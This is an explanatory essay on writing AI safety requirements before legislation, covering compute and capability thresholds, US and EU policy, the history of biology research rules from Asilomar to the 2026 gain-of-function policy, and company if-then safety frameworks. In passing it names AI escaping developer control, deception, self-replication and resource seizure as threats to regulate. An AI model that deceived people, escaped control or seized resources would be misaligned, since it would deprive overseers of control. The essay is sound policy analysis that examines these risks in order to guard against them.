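# Defining safety requirements in advance to focus AI regulation on serious risks

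## What a safety requirement contains and why it might be written before the law

Some AI regulation deals with large-scale dangers, such as a very capable model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems that many people depend on, or escaping its developer's control. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have worked on such rules since the early 2020s. For each bill, they have to decide technical questions, such as which models are dangerous enough to regulate and what a developer must do about the danger. Academics, AI companies, standards bodies and campaign groups have written definitions in advance, hoping that a later law would use them. People disagree about whether this work keeps the law focused on the gravest hazards or builds early mistakes into it.

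The term "AI legislation" covers laws about very different harms. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Some of those bills concern deepfakes, others biased decision systems, others rogue AI, and the press calls them all "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms into six groups: misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. A Tennessee law that extends artists' publicity rights to AI copies of their voices has almost nothing in common with a rule on models that could help build weapons. The total doesn't show how many of the bills address catastrophic harm. When British ministers planned a narrow bill on the most advanced models, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative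 Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, warned that "AI bill" would be a misleading name for it.

### Turning a slogan into a rule

Few people would oppose the requirement "AI systems must be safe", but nobody could enforce it. It covers a spam filter as much as a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), and a regulator would have to decide case by case what "safe" means.

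A usable safety requirement has four parts. The trigger is the test that decides whether a model or developer falls under the rule. The target harm is what the rule exists to prevent. The duty is what the developer must do, and the check is how anyone else finds out whether the developer did it. A preparatory definition specifies one or more of these parts before the binding rule exists. A drafter might build up the slogan like this:

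| Part | Words the drafter adds | Who or what drops out | What a regulator can now verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations must make it safe" | Firms that only use AI, small developers, narrow scientific models | How many chips ran, and for how long |
| Target harm | "... must keep it from helping anyone carry out a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people" | The same developer's troubles with deepfakes, biased hiring tools and copyright | Whether the developer's risk assessment deals with biological attack |
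| Duty | "... must test before release how far the model helps a non-expert make such a weapon, and must hold back a model that gives real help until safeguards block it" | Models that do badly on the test, whose developers owe the test and nothing more | Whether a test report exists and predates the release |
| Check | "... must give its test records to an independent verifier, which reruns part of the test and reports to the regulator" | Nobody | Whether the reported results are true |

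The trigger is the main limit on what the requirement covers, and a developer can check it before spending any money. Training compute is the product of four quantities that engineers know in advance: the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40 per cent of that. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and cross the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 145 days. A company planning a 60-day run on the same chips knows the rule won't apply to it.

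The same trigger excludes small specialised models that design toxins or pathogens, which a biologist might want covered. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) deliberately left narrow models out of their definition because they thought more targeted law would suit such models better. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both approaches are defensible, but somebody has to decide how to treat narrow models, and a drafter who has written only "AI systems must be safe" has overlooked that decision.

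Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use a similar breakdown in *From Principles to Rules*, with three components: regulatory target, requirements and enforcement. Their "target" means the people and systems the law covers. Keeping the harm separate from the target is useful because most triggers do not measure harm.

### Compute, capability and harm

A compute threshold triggers a rule based on the number of operations used to train a model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. A harm threshold sets how large a harm must be before the rule applies. The table's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers.

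Compute, capability and harm thresholds differ in how early anyone can measure them. A developer can estimate compute before training starts. It can test capability only once the model exists, so a capability threshold is little use in a rule about how to train. Nobody can count casualties until after the event, so applying a harm threshold to earlier conduct requires a forecast.

The definitions that are easiest to apply track risk least accurately. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions with several layers of proxy are especially likely to stop serving their purpose, most likely because better algorithms let developers build capable models with less compute. A capability threshold removes one layer, but capability is hard to measure. Executive Order 14110 also had a broad definition based on "high levels of performance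 at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", which can't be measured as directly as the number of operations recorded in a log. Defining the category directly by risk would be most accurate, since it could exempt a model that is highly capable and demonstrably harmless, but the science of measuring risk is even less developed.

Most drafters combine a compute threshold with capability tests. Developers of models above the threshold test them for dangerous capabilities and take on further obligations if they find any. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops from the summer of 2023, describe two ways to design such a combination. A law can set a very high compute threshold and use further criteria to add other models, or it can cover many models at first and let companies earn an exemption.

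Some proposals use none of these triggers. Carnegie Endowment scholars (2025) would regulate the company instead of the model or its use, and offer sample statutory language. Another approach would follow the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which prohibits the unlicensed manufacture of any "new" chemical, meaning one that is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. A similar AI law would cover unfamiliar models and stop covering each one as regulators came to understand it. This would keep the category current without amending the law, but someone would still have to decide when a model had become familiar.

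### Principles, rules and who fills in the detail

Each part of a requirement can be written as a specific rule or a broad principle. Schuett and colleagues explain the choice with motorway driving. "Do not exceed 70 miles per hour" is a rule, so drivers know in advance what is required and a camera can check whether they comply. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, which leaves drivers to work out what it requires and officials to judge them afterwards. The rule is easy to enforce, but it always fits its purpose imperfectly. It is over-inclusive because it catches some people who are driving fast but safely, and under-inclusive because it misses others who are driving slowly but dangerously. Rules also make it easier to comply on paper while defeating their purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. A principle fits the purpose better but gives everyone less certainty.

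In 2024 they advised regulating frontier AI through principles at first, supervising companies closely, building up expert regulators, and moving towards rules as good practice emerged. They based this on a review of nine safety practices listed by the British government, asking of each how well people understood the risk, whether anyone knew what conduct would reduce it, and what incentives each party had. They concluded that reporting duties could already be specific, since governments knew roughly what information they wanted and companies had reasons to withhold it. Requirements to test for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract, because the methods were new and a developer knew best how to draw out its own model's abilities. Toner and Fist had reached a similar view a year earlier. They judged that a registry giving government sight of frontier models was ready for law, that security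 standards were nearly ready, and that mandatory capability tests were premature. Some parts of a requirement can therefore be defined earlier than others, so it makes little sense to support or oppose early definition in every case.

The advice has a weakness, which Schuett and colleagues partly concede. They assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, but also that developers should interpret the principles. They rely on close supervision by regulators to reconcile these assumptions, yet they say regulators lacked the necessary expertise. They acknowledge that a more rule-heavy approach may be better if any of their seven assumptions fails.

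Specificity also depends on who writes the detail. A legislature can fix a number in the statute or instruct an agency to set it later. The Tony Blair Institute paper recommended that Parliament keep thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats largely out of primary legislation. The history of US export controls on supercomputers supports this. In the 1990s the controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless, which left the controls ineffective for several years.

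Delegation can also be slow. *Legal Considerations* explains that a US agency amending a definition must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them. This can take several months to several years, and White House review of significant rules typically adds months more. Courts have also become less deferential to agencies. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor", a term in an energy statute, to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won in 2011 because courts then accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so the same definition would now be harder to defend.

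Congress can avoid the problem by expressly authorising an agency to define "frontier model". It has to word that authority carefully, because permission to change a compute threshold may not include permission to measure something other than compute. It is probably safest for the statute to specify the purpose, the harm, and who may change the trigger and how, and for the agency to set the numbers.

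### The argument for defining first

The case for preparatory definitions rests on four premises, and they are not equally strong.

One reason to write a safety requirement before the law is that lawmakers act quickly after an incident or when a political opening comes, and whatever is unfinished by then stays unfinished. *The case for targeted regulation*, published in late 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar argument. It urged governments to act within eighteen months, a period that ended in spring 2026, because delay risked "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would hamper progress and prevent little. To show how fast AI was changing, it cited SWE-bench, a set of real-world coding problems on which the best score had risen from 1.96 per cent in October 2023 to 49 per cent a year later. Anthropic said any law should make companies publish their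 safety policies and test results, with some means of verifying them, should reward policies that work, and should be simple and "as surgical as possible". It offered its own safety policy as a prototype.

Anthropic's post predicted a panic but did not document one, so it is evidence only of what a leading developer feared. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid technological change does not call for equally rapid lawmaking, and that legislators who write out of fear often write badly. On that view, having a text ready does harm because it removes a delay in which the fear might have passed. A defender can reasonably reply that frightened legislators will pass something anyway and are better off with a good draft available, but this assumes that the draft will still be good when they use it.

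Legal definitions can be hard to adapt to new technology, and carefully written ones can be the hardest. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital audio tape to become the standard way of copying music at home, and it wrote a detailed scheme of royalties on "digital audio recording devices" before many households owned one. The definitions excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. Less than six years later, an early MP3 player called the Rio came out, which copied files from a hard drive. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover it, and acknowledged that this decision would gut the statute. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that because AI moves quickly, governments should put effort into the machinery that produces rules, such as registers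 of frontier models and of autonomous agents, as well as into the substance of the rules. Governments can still define requirements early, but someone should have the standing power to replace a definition so that it does less damage if it becomes outdated.

The next premise, that lawmakers use text that already exists, is the one the record supports best. Curl and Rozenshtein note that after Colorado passed its 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems, other states wrote variations on it. California's SB 1047, a frontier safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Executive Order 14110. Campaigners plan on such borrowing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, has drafted a model product-liability bill for state legislatures to adopt that includes a definition of "frontier AI model".

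If lawmakers copy existing definitions, it matters who wrote them. The contributors to Anderljung and colleagues' white paper included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that the only openly available guidelines on how to count training compute came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The choice of which operations to count can determine whether a developer near a compute threshold is regulated. This doesn't show that a given definition is wrong, and excluding the companies would make the definitions less accurate, since much of the expertise is in those companies. But it does suggest that a legislature should want more than one draft to consider. The Tony Blair Institute paper similarly called the safety pledges that sixteen companies had made in Seoul in 2024 a good starting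 point, but advised ministers against writing existing pledges into primary legislation.

A third premise is that a precise trigger spares low-risk activity. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and each does so once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), so a compute trigger would affect almost no one else. An imprecise law can cover harmless activity. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", and on a literal reading hundreds of millions of Americans break it every week by sharing a password or looking at social media at work. Prosecutors brought several cases on that reading before the courts interpreted the law more narrowly.

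Yet people can see how to get around a precise rule. US banks must report transactions above $10,000, so, as Toner and Fist observe, people who want to avoid scrutiny split large payments into small ones. States also find ways around rules. In 1967 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that travelled along an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was not strictly in orbit. The two governments closed this gap only in 1979. The 10^26 threshold has also had a gap, since by 2026 developers were building leading models below it.

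*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating AI's uses and effects, and using technical proxies sparingly. In 2024, Anthropic had objected to regulation by use because a general chatbot has no single use to regulate. That objection seems right for a model that can write a poem or explain a toxin, but much less so for a tool that screens job applicants, where the harm comes from the use.

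The last premise, a political one, is that people can agree on how to respond to a danger without agreeing on how likely it is. Suppose one person thinks there is a 1% chance that models will soon guide a novice through making a pathogen, and another thinks it nearly certain. Both can accept that a developer whose model does so should tightly restrict access to it. Company safety policies take this if-then form, which is useful because experts dispute whether the worst risks will ever arrive.

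The agreement holds for the general form of a conditional rule, but it is doubtful for any version specific enough to enforce. Schuett and colleagues found that experts disagree widely about which safeguards would be adequate for which dangerous capabilities, and the "then" half of the rule has to specify those safeguards. The "if" half also costs money, because developers must run the tests whether or not a model ever fails them, so a person who thinks the danger is negligible has a fair reason to object.

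### A ban defined by its outcome

Some campaigners have proposed an international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Several versions define what is banned by its outcome, covering anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer explains why this fails. The proof that a system fell under the ban would be the extinction the ban is meant to prevent, which would leave nobody to enforce the law.

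In terms of the four parts, such a ban has a target harm but no trigger. The lawyer's claim that it can never apply in time is arguable, because the word "could" in the ban might in principle let a regulator act on a forecast. But the ban contains no test for the forecast, so a developer would contest every application, and the regulator could show a court only an estimate on which experts differ enormously. In practice, the regulator would wait for proof, which would come too late.

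Nuclear agreements set thresholds for precursors, which inspectors can check without estimating the probability of war. The essay's examples include 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. For AI, the author would look to capabilities such as self-replication, deception and seizing resources, and warns that if safety specialists do not define these, policymakers will use whatever is easiest to measure, probably compute.

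A precise safety requirement can still set the wrong limit. One reader answered the essay with a proposal to ban the training of any model that has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 operations, or is likely to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A regulator could apply these limits immediately, but they would have outlawed products that were already on sale and had not caused extinction. *Legal Considerations* puts the training compute of the most capable models of 2024 at up to 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the proposed limit. The reader conceded that the limits might be too strict, or too lax if better algorithms one day let someone train a dangerous system on a desktop computer. Physicists can calculate the critical mass of plutonium, but nobody has yet found a corresponding quantity for AI.

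## Rules for hazardous biology research, 1975 to 2026

Biologists have no counterpart to the critical mass of plutonium either, but they have written safety rules for fifty years. Twice in the United States, scientists described a hazard before the government regulated it. In the 1970s they feared that moving genes between species might accidentally create a dangerous organism. From 2004 they turned to dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results someone could also use to do harm. The government put the scientists' categories from both periods into federal rules, and officials and researchers were still arguing over some of the same wording in late 2026.

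### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from an animal virus into a common gut bacterium. A scientist at another laboratory telephoned him in alarm because some people suspected the virus could cause cancer in humans. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the worry at first but abandoned the experiment a few months later.

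In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily pause two types of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains, one type gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already carry. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. For experiments with other animal DNA, the letter warned only that scientists should not undertake them lightly. It also called for a meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

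The participants replaced most of the pause with graded safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set the governing principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four levels. Minimal-risk work needed little more than the habits of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. High-risk work needed air locks, showers on the way out, treated exhaust air and host organisms that could grow only in the laboratory.

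Scientists chose the level mainly by the source of the DNA. Combining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature usually counted as minimal risk. DNA from mammals and birds counted as moderate risk because it was more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that infect people. Under the statement, scientists were to defer a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. The 10-litre limit works much like a compute threshold because anyone can measure a volume in advance, and the drafters paired it with a condition about what the organism could do.

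Berg and his co-organisers acknowledged that they didn't know the risks. They called the ratings interim, expected to revise them up or down, and wanted the standards to be strictest at the start. Their statement had a trigger, a target harm and duties, but almost no check. Each lead scientist would decide whether a case needed more protection than the statement suggested.

### The NIH guidelines and the bills that failed

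The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months after the conference. According to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, NIH modeled them on the conference's containment rules. NIH made the guidelines binding without a vote in Congress by making compliance a condition of its grants. It also required universities to set up committees to review experiments.

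The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound only institutions that took NIH money, so private companies could ignore them. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, many of which would have extended the rules to industry. Senator Edward Kennedy's version would have created a national commission to regulate the field. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, new evidence suggested that the standard laboratory bacteria were unlikely to cause an epidemic, and Congress passed none of them. In 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance requiring every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for it, to follow the NIH guidelines. The council could act quickly partly because it had a detailed text to adopt.

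NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years it had exempted most routine experiments or moved them to the lowest levels of containment. The 1976 rules had therefore restricted too much research, as the scientists at Asilomar had partly expected. NIH could correct this because it controlled the guidelines and didn't have to ask Congress to change them. A statute might have fixed the early containment levels for longer, though some of the bills would also have left the details to a regulator.

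The trigger for the guidelines has lasted half a century, much longer than the original containment levels. It is based on the technique that was new in 1975. The guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, so a laboratory that studies a natural pathogen without altering its genes falls outside them. Other rules cover part of this gap, notably the federal regulations on possessing certain dangerous agents. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research". In a table of the proposed changes, NIH (2026) includes toxins, prions and unmodified agents that cause human disease in the new policy's scope. The comment period closed in October, and NIH had not adopted the draft by late November.

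### What Asilomar left off its agenda

The organisers limited the conference to accidents that might harm laboratory workers, the public or other species. They left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

Others had wanted a wider discussion from the beginning. When Berg described his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued over the ethics until midnight. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards, according to an account Cobb quotes. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* says the American public often saw recombinant DNA as a step towards redesigning human beings, although the researchers had quite different aims. Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private.

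Cobb's own criticism is that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist and prominent campaigner against biological weapons, did not attend. Cobb argues that Meselson would have improved the participants' understanding of that threat. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the international Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, only a month after the conference. The convention is a treaty between states, however, and does not specify which experiments a university should review.

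The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree, since the meeting lasted only four days and people who disagreed about genetically engineering humans could still agree on air locks. Leaving out weapons is harder to defend. Some experiments that the participants deferred as accident risks, such as work with toxin genes, also had obvious potential for deliberate misuse, so they could have discussed both dangers without changing the subject much.

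### Seven experiments of concern

Categories for deliberate misuse followed almost thirty years later. In 2001 Australian researchers accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). That autumn someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, asked a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink to study what oversight biology needed.

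The committee's 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven "experiments of concern". It described them by their results:

- making a vaccine ineffective
- making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- making a pathogen easier to transmit
- changing which species it infects
- helping it escape detection
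- enabling someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee wanted informed scientists to review such experiments before anyone carried them out or published them, but it did not propose a ban. The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which identified its own seven types of dual-use research in June 2007. The board dropped weapon-making as a separate type and added two others: making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct pathogen. Its list was still only a recommendation, and no federal rule required funding agencies to screen proposals against it.

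The effect of that delay became clear in late 2011. Two NIH-funded teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. The work clearly matched the 2004 categories on transmission and host range, but the board examined it only when the teams tried to publish. By then the virus existed, and the board was deciding what to do with two manuscripts. It first recommended publishing them with some details removed. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how that compromise failed, leaving the members to choose between full publication and none. In March 2012 they supported publishing revised versions in full.

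The same month, the government issued its first general policy on dual-use research. It covered only studies that involved an agent or toxin on a fixed list of 15 and could be expected to produce one of seven types of result, which were similar to the board's. The funding agency then had to assess the risks and agree on a plan to reduce them. Flu researchers continued their voluntary halt on the disputed work until January 2013. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that officials released two more sets of rules that February, covering H5N1 and other agents. A 2014 policy gave universities their own duties.

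In 2004 the experts supplied a target harm and most of a trigger, but these protected nobody until an agency adopted them. Turning the expert list into a binding text took eight years, and the government finished it during a crisis over work that the list already described.

### How the scope widened

The 2012 policy exempted almost all of biology. A researcher who worked on tuberculosis or the common cold could see that the agent wasn't on the list and carry on. But the list also contained no coronavirus. The Covid-19 pandemic later drew attention to US-funded studies in Wuhan that manipulated bat coronaviruses, and Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) cites concern about those studies as a reason for tighter rules. People still dispute where the pandemic came from, but the list had this gap regardless of its origin.

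A 2017 framework extended oversight to research that enhanced a "potential pandemic pathogen", whether or not the pathogen was on a list, but defined such a pathogen as both highly transmissible and highly virulent. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, an article published in *Science* in 2022, explains that the drafters wanted to deal with the most serious risks first. Covid-19 showed that high virulence was a poor marker of seriousness, since the disease killed fewer than 1 per cent of infected people and still caused enormous mortality. A virus that kills half of the 1 million people it infects causes 500,000 deaths, while one that kills 0.5 per cent of 1 billion causes 5 million. Early definitions meant to limit a law to the gravest hazards can therefore exclude a grave hazard that looks mild by the chosen measure.

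A 2024 policy replaced the earlier ones. It covered many more agents and required closer review for pathogens with pandemic potential, though *Science* described it as narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus. He called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

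The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace the policy within 120 days and meanwhile suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. Several experts thought the wording vague and too broad, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch, who then worked there, gave the order only cautious support. On 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, the United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, announcing a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach.

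| Policy | Agents covered | Results covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named agents and toxins | Seven types, such as greater resistance to drugs | Agency review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Pathogens both highly transmissible and highly virulent | Greater transmissibility or virulence | Review by the health department before funding |
| 2024 | A much longer list, plus pathogens with pandemic potential | A wider set of types | Review by the institution and the funding agency, stricter for pandemic potential |
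| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven types, where serious harm to society could follow | No federal funding |

The seven results in the 2026 policy are nearly the same as those of 2012, and most of them go back to the 2004 report. The government removed the list of agents and now prohibits research that matches one of the results, instead of reviewing it. Fink's committee wrote the original categories to start a conversation among scientists, and the government now uses them, slightly reworded, to decide which work it refuses to fund.

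### Where the 2026 rules stand

Now that the list is gone, two phrases limit the policy's scope. The policy bans an experiment if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and it aims to achieve, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven results. Research that "could potentially" have such a result goes to a new independent review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days. The policy does not define "substantial risk", although that phrase separates research that nobody can fund from research that an agency may fund after review.

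The second phrase is defined, but loosely. It covers both a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an agricultural commodity. According to a footnote, officials must weigh these consequences against possible medical benefits, so even the prohibition depends on their judgement.

The first projects affected were 40 that NIH paused in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function research. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to a *Science* report that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Others studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens directly. NIH made these decisions under the executive order, before the July policy, so they are evidence about the order and how officials read it. But the policy keeps most of the order's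 wording, and NIH has left the projects paused.

Lipsitch has become more critical of the rules as they have become stricter. He told *Science* that the ways officials might apply the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (reproduced in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the government had defined several categories broadly and that shutting down this work would weaken the response to outbreaks. However, the policy's supporters have a good point about independent oversight. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is outside the policy.

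Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to give research institutions detailed guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no NIH guidance on this policy. Researchers faced penalties for violating the ban but had no agreed way to tell whether it covered their experiments.

### A list of agents or a description of outcomes

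A researcher can check a list of microbes in a minute, before spending any money. But an unlisted microbe may already be dangerous, or the experiment may make it so. A rule that describes outcomes covers both cases, but it requires researchers to predict their results. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that they often can't, which is why they do the experiment. Think Global Health reports that some scientists had the same trouble with other US policies, whose criteria they found subjective.

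The penalties give researchers a reason to avoid projects whose risks are hard to forecast. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Declaring a doubtful project means a risk assessment and a wait for review, so sensible researchers will often switch to a safer topic, and no official will record the study they didn't do. By contrast, when a list omits a dangerous agent, critics can at least name it and ask for its addition.

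The 2024 policy's combination of a long list and a description of outcomes looks more sensible than a list alone. The absence of coronaviruses shows how much a short list can miss, and an agency that waits for an accident before adding a name has waited too long. Under the 2024 policy, the list settled most cases, and the description dealt with pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Lipsitch, who wanted strict rules, also found the policy clear. But the executive order arrived a day before the policy was due to start, so nobody learned how well it would have worked. The new review body could recover some of that clarity if its annual public reports explain its recommendations, since researchers could then compare their own plans with earlier cases.

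### How far the comparison with AI goes

People worried about AI have long looked to this history. *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study by Katja Grace for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether scientists at Asilomar had identified and reduced a risk in advance, and what people working on AI might learn from the case.

The choice between regulating experiments by a list of agents and regulating them by outcome closely resembles the choice between a compute threshold and a capability threshold for AI. A list of agents and a compute threshold are both easy to check, but both miss dangers that arise in other ways. AI developers can test a finished model for a dangerous ability before they release it, whereas a biologist may learn that an experiment makes a pathogen more transmissible only by creating that pathogen. A capability threshold for release therefore depends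 less on prediction than an outcome-based rule for experiments does.

The comparison with AI is weakest on enforcement. NIH could turn an expert statement into a rule because it paid for the research. Private money funds most frontier AI, so a condition on research grants would miss the main developers. Biology has the same problem on a smaller scale. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it, and according to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. A separate federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same limit. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend screening to all other buyers and that the legislative text already exists. The failed bills of the 1970s suggest that drafted text is not enough to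 get a law passed.

Biologists also acted at an earlier stage than AI regulators now can. The scientists at Asilomar paused a technique that, as they wrote, had no practical application yet, and the pause mainly affected their own research. AI companies would have to pause products they already sell. NIH could also relax its guidelines as researchers gained experience with the same basic technique. The harmlessness of last year's AI model is much weaker evidence that next year's will be safe, so whoever can revise an AI rule will need to be able to tighten it quickly as well as loosen it.

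The two fields now overlap in software that helps design biological agents, which the federal policy barely covers. The 2026 ban does not cover purely computational research, even when a scientist uses it to design a new agent, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in the software, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

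## Company safety frameworks as drafts for regulation

Before any law required it, AI companies wrote their own rules for models that might help someone make a biological weapon. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which require the company to have stated safeguards in place if a model has a specified dangerous capability. California, New York and the European Union have since built frameworks into their rules for the largest developers, so how well the companies wrote them now matters legally.

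### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer first names a tripwire capability, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

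The test is the hardest step. Ideally, testers would give ordinary people some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to carry out the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless microbe, which is slow and expensive, or give the model an exam, which is quick. An exam is mainly useful when the model fails it, because a model that does badly on easy biology questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, while one that does well may still be little help with laboratory work. Even a failure can mislead if the testers prompted the model poorly. Karnofsky therefore proposed a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests suggest the model is near the tripwire.

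He argued that voluntary commitments of this kind would be prototypes for regulation. Companies would try tests and safeguards, learn which were practical, and build agreement on a form that governments could later enforce.

### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and others joined later. Twelve had published frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed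 the pledge nor published a framework.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require large developers to publish a safety framework, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must supply one to the regulator. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the principles behind its policy and similar ones had helped inform these rules. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because AI companies had already been publishing this type of document for two years.

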